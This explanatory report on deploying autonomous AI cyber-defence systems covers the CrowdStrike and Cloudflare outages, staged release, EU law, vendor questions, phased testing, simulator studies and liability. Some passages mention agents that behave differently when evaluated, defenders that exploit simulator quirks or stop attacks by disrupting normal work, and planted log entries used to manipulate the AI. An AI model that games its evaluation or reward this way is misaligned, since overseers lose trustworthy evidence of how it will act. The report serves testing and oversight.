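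On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them specified a value for the 21st input. The program that checks new rules approved this one because the program was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list. This code ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer.

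According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The correction came too late for many machines, which were already restarting endlessly or stuck in recovery mode. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the next day, estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Geller (2026) puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

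CrowdStrike had released the faulty rule to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, not to block anything. Running a new rule in shadow mode protects against wrong decisions, but the update can still crash the machine.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. The model relies on a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so the model could keep up with new bots.

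Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC caused the query that built the file to return duplicate rows. The traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded that limit, the software stopped with an error instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Some of the published figures do not agree. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to go from 60 to over 200. Cloudflare also gives the start as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. Core traffic was largely back by 14:30, about three hours after either time, but a follow-up post by Cloudflare (2025) gives a duration of about two hours and ten minutes. All services had recovered by 17:06.

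Diagnosis took most of that time. At first only part of the database produced the bad file, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad versions arrived. Engineers suspected an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down as well. The engineers did not stop distributing new files until 14:24.

On Cloudflare's older traffic software, the same file caused false containment. Websites stayed up, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many genuine visitors. Most customers could not log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because its login page depended on another service that had failed.

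### What would have caught each fault

| Practice | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare, November |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation where the software uses the data | The sensor counts the inputs and skips the rule | The traffic software rejects the file and keeps the old one |
| Tests with realistic values | A specific value in the 21st field crashes a test machine | A test after the permission change finds duplicate rows |
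| Staged release | If 1% of machines receive the rule first, about 85,000 crash instead of 8.5 million | Errors appear in a small part of the network |
| Automatic reversal | The rule stops spreading, but crashed machines still need repair | The previous file returns within minutes |
| Less code in the kernel | The sensor fails, but Windows probably keeps running | No effect |

CrowdStrike validated its rules, but the validator was built on the same mistaken assumption it should have caught. A check is more dependable if it runs where the software uses the data and compares the rule with the inputs the sensor actually has. Memory-safe code alone would not have been enough either. Cloudflare's failing program was written in Rust, which kept it from reading the wrong memory, but it still stopped and interrupted traffic. A program that stops abruptly in the Windows kernel can crash the computer,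 whatever language it is written in.

Within a week, CrowdStrike added a check on the length of the list. By August 2024 it was also releasing rules in stages, pausing to collect telemetry before each wider release, and letting customers choose when and where to accept them.

*Code Orange*, Cloudflare's account of about six months of changes completed by May 2026, describes a system that releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and can reverse them automatically. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps the last good version. Emergency access, previously limited to a few people, now covers 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. AI reviewers check code against mandatory rules, which forbid the shortcut that caused the November crash.

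If no good version is available, Cloudflare's bot service will "fail open", letting traffic through unscored. This is sensible for a website whose owner would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away. But if a product protecting a payment server failed open, an attacker who could crash the detector would have a way past it. The customer should choose between failing open and failing closed for each service, and the product should raise an alarm in both cases.

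### Moving defence products out of the kernel

Security companies put code in the kernel because code there starts early, can monitor almost everything and can stop a malicious program before it runs. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began working with these companies on an alternative. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced in *What's next* (2026) that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. The platform lets security products monitor and block activity involving files, processes and the Windows registry while running outside the kernel, like ordinary programs. Windows also has recovery mechanisms designed to restore the machine if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

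Products are only beginning to use the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender plan their first versions for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in early 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, so a similar fault in its remaining kernel code could still crash a computer.

In March, Geller reported several doubts about moving security software out of the kernel. The Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich said that software outside the kernel is notified of a new process only after it has started, perhaps too late to stop a brief attack. Microsoft's new platform can block events, which may partly address this. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that malware would run at the same level as the security software and could shut it down. ESET's Tony Anscombe said criminals already use tools built to disable security products, and he expects products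 to keep using a mix of kernel and non-kernel code. A buyer should therefore ask which functions remain in the kernel and whether the maker can change their behaviour without a staged release.

### Fast protection against staged release

Makers skip rollout stages because attackers move quickly. Suppose a maker sends a new rule to 1% of machines, waits ten minutes, extends it to 10%, waits another ten and then releases it to everyone. Most customers get the protection 20 minutes late, and criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine.

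The delay from staging an update is usually worth it. Suppose one update in 10,000 has a fault as costly as CrowdStrike's. At $5 billion per fault, releasing an update to everyone at once carries an expected loss of about $500,000. Staging prevents nearly all of that loss if monitoring catches the fault in the first group. A 20-minute delay is then justified unless attacks during it would cost the maker's customers more than about $500,000. A fast-spreading worm could cost them more than that, but most new rules address much slower threats.

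Even short pauses between stages can catch faults that appear at once. Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November problem three minutes after the first errors. But a staged release only helps if people can notice a fault before the release finishes. Railway's staged release in February 2026 was apparently complete within 14 minutes, before anyone had noticed that it was shutting down legitimate programs. The order of release also affects who bears the risk. Cloudflare now sends some changes to its free customers before its paying ones, which limits the damage to the business but places more of the risk on people with no contract to protect them.

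Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with a firewall change meant to block attacks. A serious flaw had just become public in React Server Components, which many websites use, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect more of each request. Cloudflare (2025) describes releasing that change gradually, as it should have. During the release, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger inspection size. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with a kill switch, and that change reached every server within seconds.

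Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code failed when it tried to read the result the rule would have produced. The fault had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic returned errors. The newer version of the software, written in Rust, did not have the fault.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on system reliability, defends kill switches but notes that every such feature adds complexity and so creates new ways to fail. A kill switch has to be fast to be useful in an emergency. On 5 December no emergency required one, because the testing tool was not harming customers and could have been changed gradually.

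A maker can resolve much of the conflict by reserving the instant channel for cases where delay would do more damage than a faulty release. It should restrict that channel to a few simple commands, such as disabling a named rule, and test each command on every type of rule beforehand. The channel also needs stronger protection than the ordinary one, since an attacker who controlled it could switch off every customer's defences within seconds.

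### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, turns many of these practices into legal duties for companies that sell connected hardware or software in the EU. It also covers cloud functions that a product needs in order to work, if the maker designed them or had them designed. A defence service that runs entirely in the cloud may instead fall under the EU's NIS2 Directive on network security.

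The regulation places some products in two "important" classes with stricter checks. Class I includes software that finds, removes or quarantines malware, systems that collect and analyse security events, and identity-management systems. Class II includes firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions. Makers can assess their own Class I products if they fully apply recognised European standards, but Class II products need an outside assessment or certification. A product's class depends on its core function, so an autonomous defence system that mainly analyses logs could fall into Class I and one that mainly blocks intrusions into Class II, even if both use the same model.

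Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. If a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the notification. A faulty update that leaves the product unable to protect important data or functions could arguably count as a severe incident, even without an attacker.

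Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027 under the timetable adopted in 2024. The EU has been revising its digital laws, so makers should check that date against the current text. They will have to deliver products with secure default settings, operate a disclosure policy and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Automatic updates must be on by default where appropriate, with a way to opt out of them or postpone them. Makers must distribute fixes "without delay", which allows a release staged over an hour but probably not one staged over months. They must also compile an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, but they need not publish it, so buyers still have to ask for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

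The EU's AI Act is likely to matter less for these products. Its recitals state that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, one of the Act's high-risk categories.

For the AI components, ASD's ACSC refers defenders to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that grew out of a British code of practice. It sets baseline security requirements under 13 principles, from design to the disposal of old models and data, and asks developers to document their models, data and prompts. The standard is voluntary, and following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. Only standards that the European Commission has cited for that law create one.

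### Questions for a vendor

Buyers can press suppliers for secure products before the law requires them. ASD's ACSC uses the term "Secure by Demand" for customers holding suppliers to account by buying only products that are secure by design. Its guidance for defenders includes two lists of questions for vendors. The table adapts nine of these questions and gives invented example answers.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
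|---|---|---|
| Which security outcomes does the AI measurably improve? | "At 40 customers, median containment time fell from 50 minutes to six. Of the isolations, 3% were wrong." | "It responds at machine speed." |
| Which functions are in production today? | "Laptop isolation. Server isolation is in trial with two customers." | "The platform supports fully autonomous response." |
| How do you protect the AI from malicious input? | "Outside testers planted 400 false log entries. Nine changed a proposal and none caused containment. Here is their report." | "The model has built-in guardrails." |
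| What happens if the AI fails? | "Fixed rules keep running and the console raises an alarm. You can disconnect the model now and watch." | "We offer 99.99% availability." |
| How can we restrict or disable it? | "You set the machines and actions, and you can revoke our access from your own login system." | "Our support team can do that for you." |
| Can you supply a machine-readable SBOM and AIBOM? | "Here are today's files, with the hosted model's version. Each release comes with new ones." | "We use only leading suppliers." |
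| Can we reconstruct a decision after an incident? | "Yes. This is the full record of a wrong isolation in May." | "The AI explains its reasoning in plain English." |
| Do you reuse our data to train models? | "No, and the contract forbids it. We delete alerts after 90 days." | "We take privacy very seriously." |
| Who is accountable when the AI is wrong? | "We investigate within two days, and the contract sets out what we pay for." | "A human is always in the loop." |

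Several of the evasive answers may be true without answering the question. A vendor that cites high availability, for instance, has told the buyer how often the service fails but not what happens to the network when it does. A young company may have no figures from 40 customers. If so, saying "we have not measured that" is more useful to the buyer than a slogan.

The Australian lists do not include a question about how the vendor releases its own updates, and after the outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare a buyer should add one. A good answer would give the size of the first group to receive an update, the length of each pause before the next group, and the conditions that trigger automatic reversal. It would cover detection rules and configuration files as well as software, and confirm that the customer can hold back updates for critical servers. "We test and sign every update" is evasive,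 because testing missed CrowdStrike's fault and a signature proves only where an update came from.

The vendor's good answers should be written into the contract so that they are binding, but the tool still needs a trial. ASD's ACSC warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations do not establish how a tool will perform in a real environment, and advises organisations to test the tool on their own systems before production use.

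## Testing before granting authority, and auditing afterwards

A trial on live systems can cause the outages that the buyer wants to avoid, so a defence system should gain authority in stages. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw an agent's authority. They set no thresholds. The conditions below are illustrative and concern one action, isolating a staff laptop.

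| Stage | What it can show | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Gross faults, such as taking every machine offline | The system beats both a fixed rule and doing nothing on networks it has not trained on | It does not, so the maker changes its goal or training |
| Replay of past incidents | Decisions on the organisation's own records | It finds the known attacks, and false containments stay under the agreed limit | A wrong decision comes from the system's goal or training |
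| Shadow mode | Decisions on today's live data | It has enough clean trials, covering a month-end and a round of patching | It misses an attack that analysts caught |
| Approval of each action | Whether commands work, what else they disrupt and whether rollback works | Rollbacks finish on time, and reviewers catch planted errors | A rollback fails, or reviewers refuse too many proposals |
| Autonomy for one reversible action | Results without prior review, under a cap | The next action starts again at replay | The system makes a serious mistake or exceeds the error limit |

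Replaying a recorded incident cannot show what the system's actions would have changed. If the system decides to isolate a clerk's workstation at 10:05, the rest of the recording still comes from a network where nobody isolated it. Incident recordings also contain only attacks that someone noticed. The organisation should add ordinary days to the replay, especially days with migrations, because legitimate work causes false containment.

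Shadow mode takes time, and people have to judge whether each proposal was right. Railway's dry run looked accurate less than two hours before the same rules shut down customers' databases. But an agent in shadow mode has fewer clues that it is being tested than it would in a staged test, because it receives the same inputs as in real use. This is an advantage because, as the agencies warn, agents may change their behaviour under evaluation.

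During the approval stage, a high approval rate is weak evidence of accuracy, since reviewers often accept wrong proposals. Someone other than the reviewer should later examine a sample of the isolated laptops to check whether isolating them was right. When the system starts acting alone, permitting one type of action at a time makes it clear which permission caused a problem. A person should decide whether to expand the system's authority, but reductions can be automatic.

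### CybORG and the Kitware study

CybORG is a simulated network in which one program attacks and another defends. It has become the standard benchmark for research on autonomous cyber agents, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026). Its fast mode represents each computer as a set of values in a program, while a slower mode, called emulation, uses virtual machines. Researchers mostly use a scenario called CAGE 2, which *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a manufacturing plant with user computers, enterprise servers and an operational server. The attacker works its way towards the operational server. The defender can, for example, remove malware or restore a machine from a clean copy.

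In October 2026, researchers at the software company Kitware used a modified CAGE 2 to study what happens when a defender's reward omits something its owner cares about. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the reward at each step as

r = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I.

H is the number of ordinary computers the attacker holds, and S is the number of servers. B is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts one. The best possible reward is zero. If the attacker holds three ordinary computers and one server and the defender restores a machine, the reward is −0.3 − 1 − 1 = −2.3. If the attacker also disrupts a machine, the reward falls to −12.3.

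The reward formula penalises restoring a computer as much as letting the attacker hold it for ten steps, so it discourages restoration unless the attacker would stay longer or spread. The penalty is the same for an idle laptop as for a busy server, whether or not the machine was compromised. Mujtaba and colleagues also deliberately left database, authentication and front-end servers out of the reward. A defender trained on this reward protected the operational server but let the attacker damage the other three kinds almost as much as if they were undefended.

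Retraining the defender for every change of priorities would be slow. The researchers instead kept the trained policy and blended it with a second policy that favours actions protecting chosen servers:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) × π<sub>trained</sub>(a | o) + α × π<sub>protect</sub>(a | o).

Here π(a | o) is the probability of choosing action a after observing o, and the blending weight α runs from 0 (only the trained policy) to 1 (only the protective one). Suppose the trained policy would restore the database server with probability 0% and the protective policy with probability 50%. With α at 0.5, the blended policy restores it with probability 25%. In the adaptive version, α is 1 while the defender detects damage to a protected server and 0 otherwise, so the protective policy takes over at least one step late.

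The table shows average results against an attacker that roams the network looking for the protected servers. The damage score measures harm to those servers, with 60% of its weight on confidentiality. Lower damage scores and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Computers in the network | Reward, doing nothing | Reward, trained policy | Reward, adaptive, protecting confidentiality | Reward, adaptive, protecting availability | Damage: trained / confidentiality / availability |
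|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3,199 | −588 | −970 | −1,842 | 0.61 / 0.28 / 0.08 |
| 31 | −5,483 | −1,054 | −1,975 | −5,353 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.08 |
| 46 | −8,343 | −2,102 | −3,264 | −11,206 | 0.59 / 0.31 / 0.08 |
| 61 | −9,248 | −2,358 | −4,332 | −17,074 | 0.61 / 0.32 / 0.08 |

Rewards are comparable only within a row, because the larger networks had longer games. Protecting confidentiality roughly halved the damage at every size and still left the rest of the network much better off than doing nothing. Protecting availability, which involves all three kinds of server, cut the damage by almost 90%, but at 46 and 61 computers it earned a worse reward than taking no action. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method scales, which is true for the chosen servers, but on the larger networks protecting those servers could have left the rest of the plant worse off.

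The researchers also tried adding a bonus for protective actions during training. With 16 computers, the bonus worked better than the adaptive method for availability (damage 0.01, reward −1,146). With 61 computers, it didn't help, and damage returned to 0.61. They suspect that the bonus became too rare a signal as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673.

Their main measure, the alignment score, is the share of steps in which the defender chose a protective action. It can be a misleading guide to damage. For confidentiality at 61 computers, the bonus-trained defender scored 0.06 and the adaptive one 0.52, yet the damage was nearly the same (0.35 and 0.32). The researchers also trained a new defender for each network size, so the results do not show how a defender trained on 16 computers would perform on 61.

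### What a simulator cannot show

Defenders in CAGE 2, a scenario in the CybORG simulator, could not isolate a machine until Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added isolation, reconnection and patching in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. An agent's score in the original scenario therefore doesn't show whether it can judge when to isolate a machine. The paper also notes that nobody uses CybORG-trained agents in real operations.

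*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 25 specialists on problems with simulators. Some simulators give the defender "magic" observations, such as a flag showing that a machine is compromised, which no real sensor provides. Many make attacker and defender take turns, whereas on a real network both act at once and isolating a machine may take minutes. If the simulator lacks realistic users, a defender can learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal work. It may also exploit quirks that exist only in the simulator.

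A test on virtual machines exposes some of these problems. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* ran simulator-trained agents in two-hour episodes on a network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff and an automated attacker. The performance measure combined damage from the attack with disruption from the defence.

| Defender | Average cost, attacker on a direct path | Average cost, exploring attacker |
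|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Only the agent trained on imperfect alerts did better than taking no action, and only against the exploring attacker. The five human volunteers did far better than any agent because they ignored most false alerts, although five people are too few for a precise comparison. The ranking also depends on how heavily the scenario's designers penalised an offline machine.

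The table leaves out other surprises. The first version of the isolation command also cut off the machine's sensor, so the defender could no longer monitor it. Some commands failed unnoticed. The simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. At one point the attacker malfunctioned, and the researchers credited the defenders until they ran an episode with no defence and saw the attack fail anyway. Every test should include a run with no defence to catch this kind of error.

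Training environments are becoming more realistic. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender on an emulated network running real software, without a separate simulator, but its attackers and users are still artificial. An organisation's habits, undocumented servers and unusual working hours appear only in its own data, so a good simulator score justifies testing the defender on a replay of that data, but not a live trial.

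### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the system makes no wrong decision in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that have not yet occurred in a trial, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. Thirty clean trials show only that the error rate is probably below 10%, and 300 show that it is probably below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials (exactly 2,995). If one error occurs, it takes about 4,700 trials.

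What counts as a trial depends on the type of error. For false containment, a trial is a harmless case in which the system could have acted. In the earlier base-rate example, 95% of alarms were correct only if the false-alarm rate was about 0.005%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 60,000 trials without a false alarm, which a SOC that examines 10,000 events a day could collect in six days. For missed attacks, a trial is a real attack. An organisation that sees 30 a year would need a century to collect 3,000, so it has to rely on exercises and accept a much looser bound on the miss rate.

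Trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 cases by varying 100 old incidents, the system may treat all variants of an incident alike, and the bound could be as weak as 3%. The rule counts only errors that somebody finds. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events before trusting a report of none. If staff notice only half of all wrong isolations, the bound doubles to 6/n.

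This calculation is unreliable against an adversary because it assumes that each kind of case turns up as often in testing as in real operation, a condition that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states explicitly. Suppose the system isolates the wrong machine only when a log contains a pattern that occurs once in a million events. The chance of meeting that pattern in 3,000 random trials is 0.3%, but an attacker who discovers it can produce it every time. Trials without failures therefore put an upper limit on the likely rate of accidental errors, but not on the rate of errors an attacker provokes. To test for provoked errors, the organisation needs testers who try to deceive the system, and it should report what they tried, for how long and the worst result they achieved.

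Networks change too, and a record from before a company moved its payroll to a new server contains no trials of the new arrangement. Updates to the defence system undermine the bound just as much. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that redesigning a robot after a failure makes the failure data obsolete, and a new model or prompt can do the same to a clean record. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for the risks of AI agents, warns that these certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

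### When to test again

An organisation should decide in advance which events send the system back to an earlier stage:

- **A new model, prompt, detection rule or parser:** replay, then a period in shadow mode.
- **A new permission or connector:** approval of each action until staff have tested the gate and the rollback.
- **A large change to the network, such as a new login system:** shadow mode for the affected machines.
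- **A wrong containment or a missed attack:** one stage back for that action until staff find the cause.
- **An error rate above the agreed limit:** approval of each action.

The last trigger needs care because some bad weeks happen by chance. If the accepted rate of wrong isolations is 1%, a system at that limit would make about five wrong isolations in 500, and 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. But checking the total every day makes a false alarm more likely over the whole period. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a running test that caps this risk, even when outcomes depend on one another.

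Full retesting takes too long for urgent updates. If a vendor changes detection rules daily, a month in shadow mode would leave every rule outdated before it took effect. A quicker check is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and review only the differences. If the versions disagree on 40 of 3,000 cases, an analyst can examine those 40 within a few hours. This check misses errors common to both versions, but the update did not introduce them. A staged release can then catch crashes that the recorded cases do not trigger. This approach works only if the customer can stay on a fixed version, which some providers of hosted models do not allow unless the contract requires it.

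### Measures worth reporting

Vendors often quote average response time, which improves if a system acts on every alert or ignores difficult attacks.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to contain an attack | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Missed attacks | 40 | 5 |
| Machines isolated | 300 | 100 |
| False containments per action taken | 80% | 5% |
| Average time to restore a wrongly isolated machine | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
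| Total time lost to false containment | 720 hours | under 2 hours |
| Actions with evidence gathered first | 20% | 95% |

System A contains attacks twelve times as fast on average, but it is worse in every other respect. The average excludes the 40 attacks it never contained, because they have no containment time.

An average also hides the spread. A system that contains 95 attacks in two minutes each and five in ten hours each averages about 32 minutes, the same as one that always takes 32 minutes. Against an intruder who takes the typical 29 minutes, the first system would contain the attack in time in 95% of cases and the second in none. A better figure is the share of all attacks, including missed ones, that the system contained within a stated deadline. The report should also state when the clock starts, because timing from the alert omits the days an intruder may have spent undetected.

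The other measures also have weaknesses. A system can lower its false containments per action by isolating hundreds of obviously infected laptops, so the organisation should report each type of action separately, along with the total number of people affected. Missed attacks are hard to count because nobody noticed them, so the organisation has to estimate them from exercises or later investigations. Gathering evidence before acting is worth little if the evidence does not support the action, as OpenSec's results suggested.

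Hicks and colleagues similarly criticise research that reports only average reward, because an agent can score well even when the reward is poorly designed. They recommend reporting which machines attackers reached and where the defender acted. They also ask for several independent training runs, because one good agent may be the result of luck.

### SecODD's seven conditions

An autonomous defence system will eventually isolate the wrong machine, and someone will have to find out why. In SecODD, Kang and colleagues list seven conditions, together called a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", that an organisation should be able to prove it met. The last column of the table gives an example of a failure to meet each one.

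| Condition | What the organisation must have | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declared envelope | A versioned operating envelope and a list of forbidden actions | Nobody can tell which version applied that night |
| Human oversight | Advance authorisation and timely review of high-impact actions | The alert reached a supervisor after the action |
| Independent evaluation | Results from attack tests and shadow mode within the envelope | The tests covered laptops, but the system acted on servers |
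| Tamper-evident logs | Inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides | The log lacks the command that caused the outage |
| Update integrity | Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline | A correction waited three weeks for approval |
| Workable override | Several override channels, and regular rehearsals of override and rollback | Both channels needed the same failed login system |
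| Incident reporting | Reports to the competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | The organisation treated the outage as routine |

For each party, Kang and colleagues then record its role, authority and duties, and the evidence it must produce. An auditor can use this record to find out who could have prevented the error.

| Party | Authority | Main duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
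| Organisation using the system, through its SOC supervisor | Take over, halt the system or suspend its authority | Write the envelope, approve high-impact actions and rehearse rollback | Envelope versions, approval records and drill results |
| Vendor | Issue safety updates and withdraw playbooks | Test the envelope, disclose known limits and deliver updates on time | Model versions, test reports and update records |
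| Managed service provider, which monitors the network for the customer | Hold actions that await approval and report incidents | Monitor as agreed, preserve telemetry and help investigators | Escalation logs and service records |

Finally, they combine the findings into a score for how far the organisation using the system should answer for the action. With w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>3</sub> as weights, it is

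L = w<sub>1</sub> × [outside the envelope] + w<sub>2</sub> × (1 − P<sub>int</sub>) + w<sub>3</sub> × [condition violated].

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and P<sub>int</sub> is the chance that a qualified person could have intervened in time. Kang and colleagues leave the weights to policymakers, and the choice can change which of two actions scores higher. Suppose one action was outside the envelope with P<sub>int</sub> at 0.9, another was inside it with P<sub>int</sub> at 0.2, and neither violated a condition. With all weights at 1, the first scores 1.1 and the second 0.8. If w<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 instead, the first scores 0.6, which is below the second. The terms also overlap, because a late alert lowers P<sub>int</sub> and can also violate the oversight condition. Until someone settles the weights, the separate findings are more useful than the score.

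### Two audits on paper

For each of two invented incidents, Kang and colleagues establish how much autonomy the system had, compare its action with the envelope, examine each party's evidence, check the seven conditions, and then decide what to change.

In the first case, an agent mistook an approved migration for ransomware. It isolated the critical server, ended the server's sessions and froze an account that a program uses to log in. The auditor classes the system as reversible and automatic, and only the envelope check fails. The organisation is responsible for not connecting its change calendar, and the supplier for a detector that was too sensitive to changing data. The auditor also faults the infrastructure provider over the delivery of logs, although the logs passed. The playbook loses its safe-harbour status until the organisation fixes the problem, and the system would lose its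 authority to act alone if it repeatedly made errors on the same kind of critical machine.

The classification is doubtful because SecODD elsewhere uses freezing such an account on a critical workload as its standard example of a high-impact action, which belongs to the strictest tier. If that tier applies, the organisation needed formal authorisation, and the audit's test of human oversight would require a record of two approvals. The scenario includes no such record, so the pass for oversight might become a fail. A playbook that bundles several actions should take the tier of its most disruptive one.

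The second incident is the mass revocation of credentials after a company's clocks drifted. The system had high-impact authority from the start. It fails on the envelope, which did not cover clock drift, and on oversight, because escalation came after the revocation. The auditor also finds that nobody had tested the agent on clock drift, that it received no signal about the maintenance, and that there was no cap on how many accounts it could revoke. The organisation loses the right to automate mass revocation. In future, any sign of clock trouble would restrict the agent to giving advice or halt it.

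These passes and fails come from the scenarios' assumptions, not from a working SOC. Operators also choose the thresholds, so an organisation that accepts an hour's delay in overriding the system will pass the oversight test more easily than one that accepts five minutes. The exercise does show that the conditions can distinguish between a system that recovered well from a mistake it should not have been able to make and one that nobody could have stopped. Trials on real incidents would be needed to establish whether different auditors reach the same findings.

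### Who answers for the loss

Meeting the seven conditions gives no legal protection, and Kang and colleagues state that they are not proposing automatic immunity. They found no existing AI or cybersecurity framework that covers how to divide the loss after a disruptive automatic action. CSET wrote in 2023 that failures of autonomous defence could leave it unclear who was at fault and how to assess the damage. It saw no need for immediate regulation, because similar questions already arise with security vendors and human defenders.

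Liability usually depends first on contracts. The organisation that runs the system generally faces its own customers' claims, then tries to recover the money from the vendor or service provider, whose terms often cap what they will pay. Disputes can still reach court. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage. The ruling did not find CrowdStrike at fault.

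In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving negligence, but companies cannot use it to recover lost sales. Britain has gone further for self-driving cars, where the insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. Autonomous cyber defence has no equivalent scheme, although SecODD would require financial cover for high-impact systems.

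ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. A policy can name the manager responsible for the system, but it does not bind a vendor or an injured customer. The agencies also warn that when several agents contribute to a decision, scattered logs can make it hard to find which one caused an error. An organisation without good records may therefore have to bear a loss that the vendor caused because it cannot prove the vendor was at fault. The contract should oblige the vendor and the service provider to preserve their evidence and hand it over after an incident.
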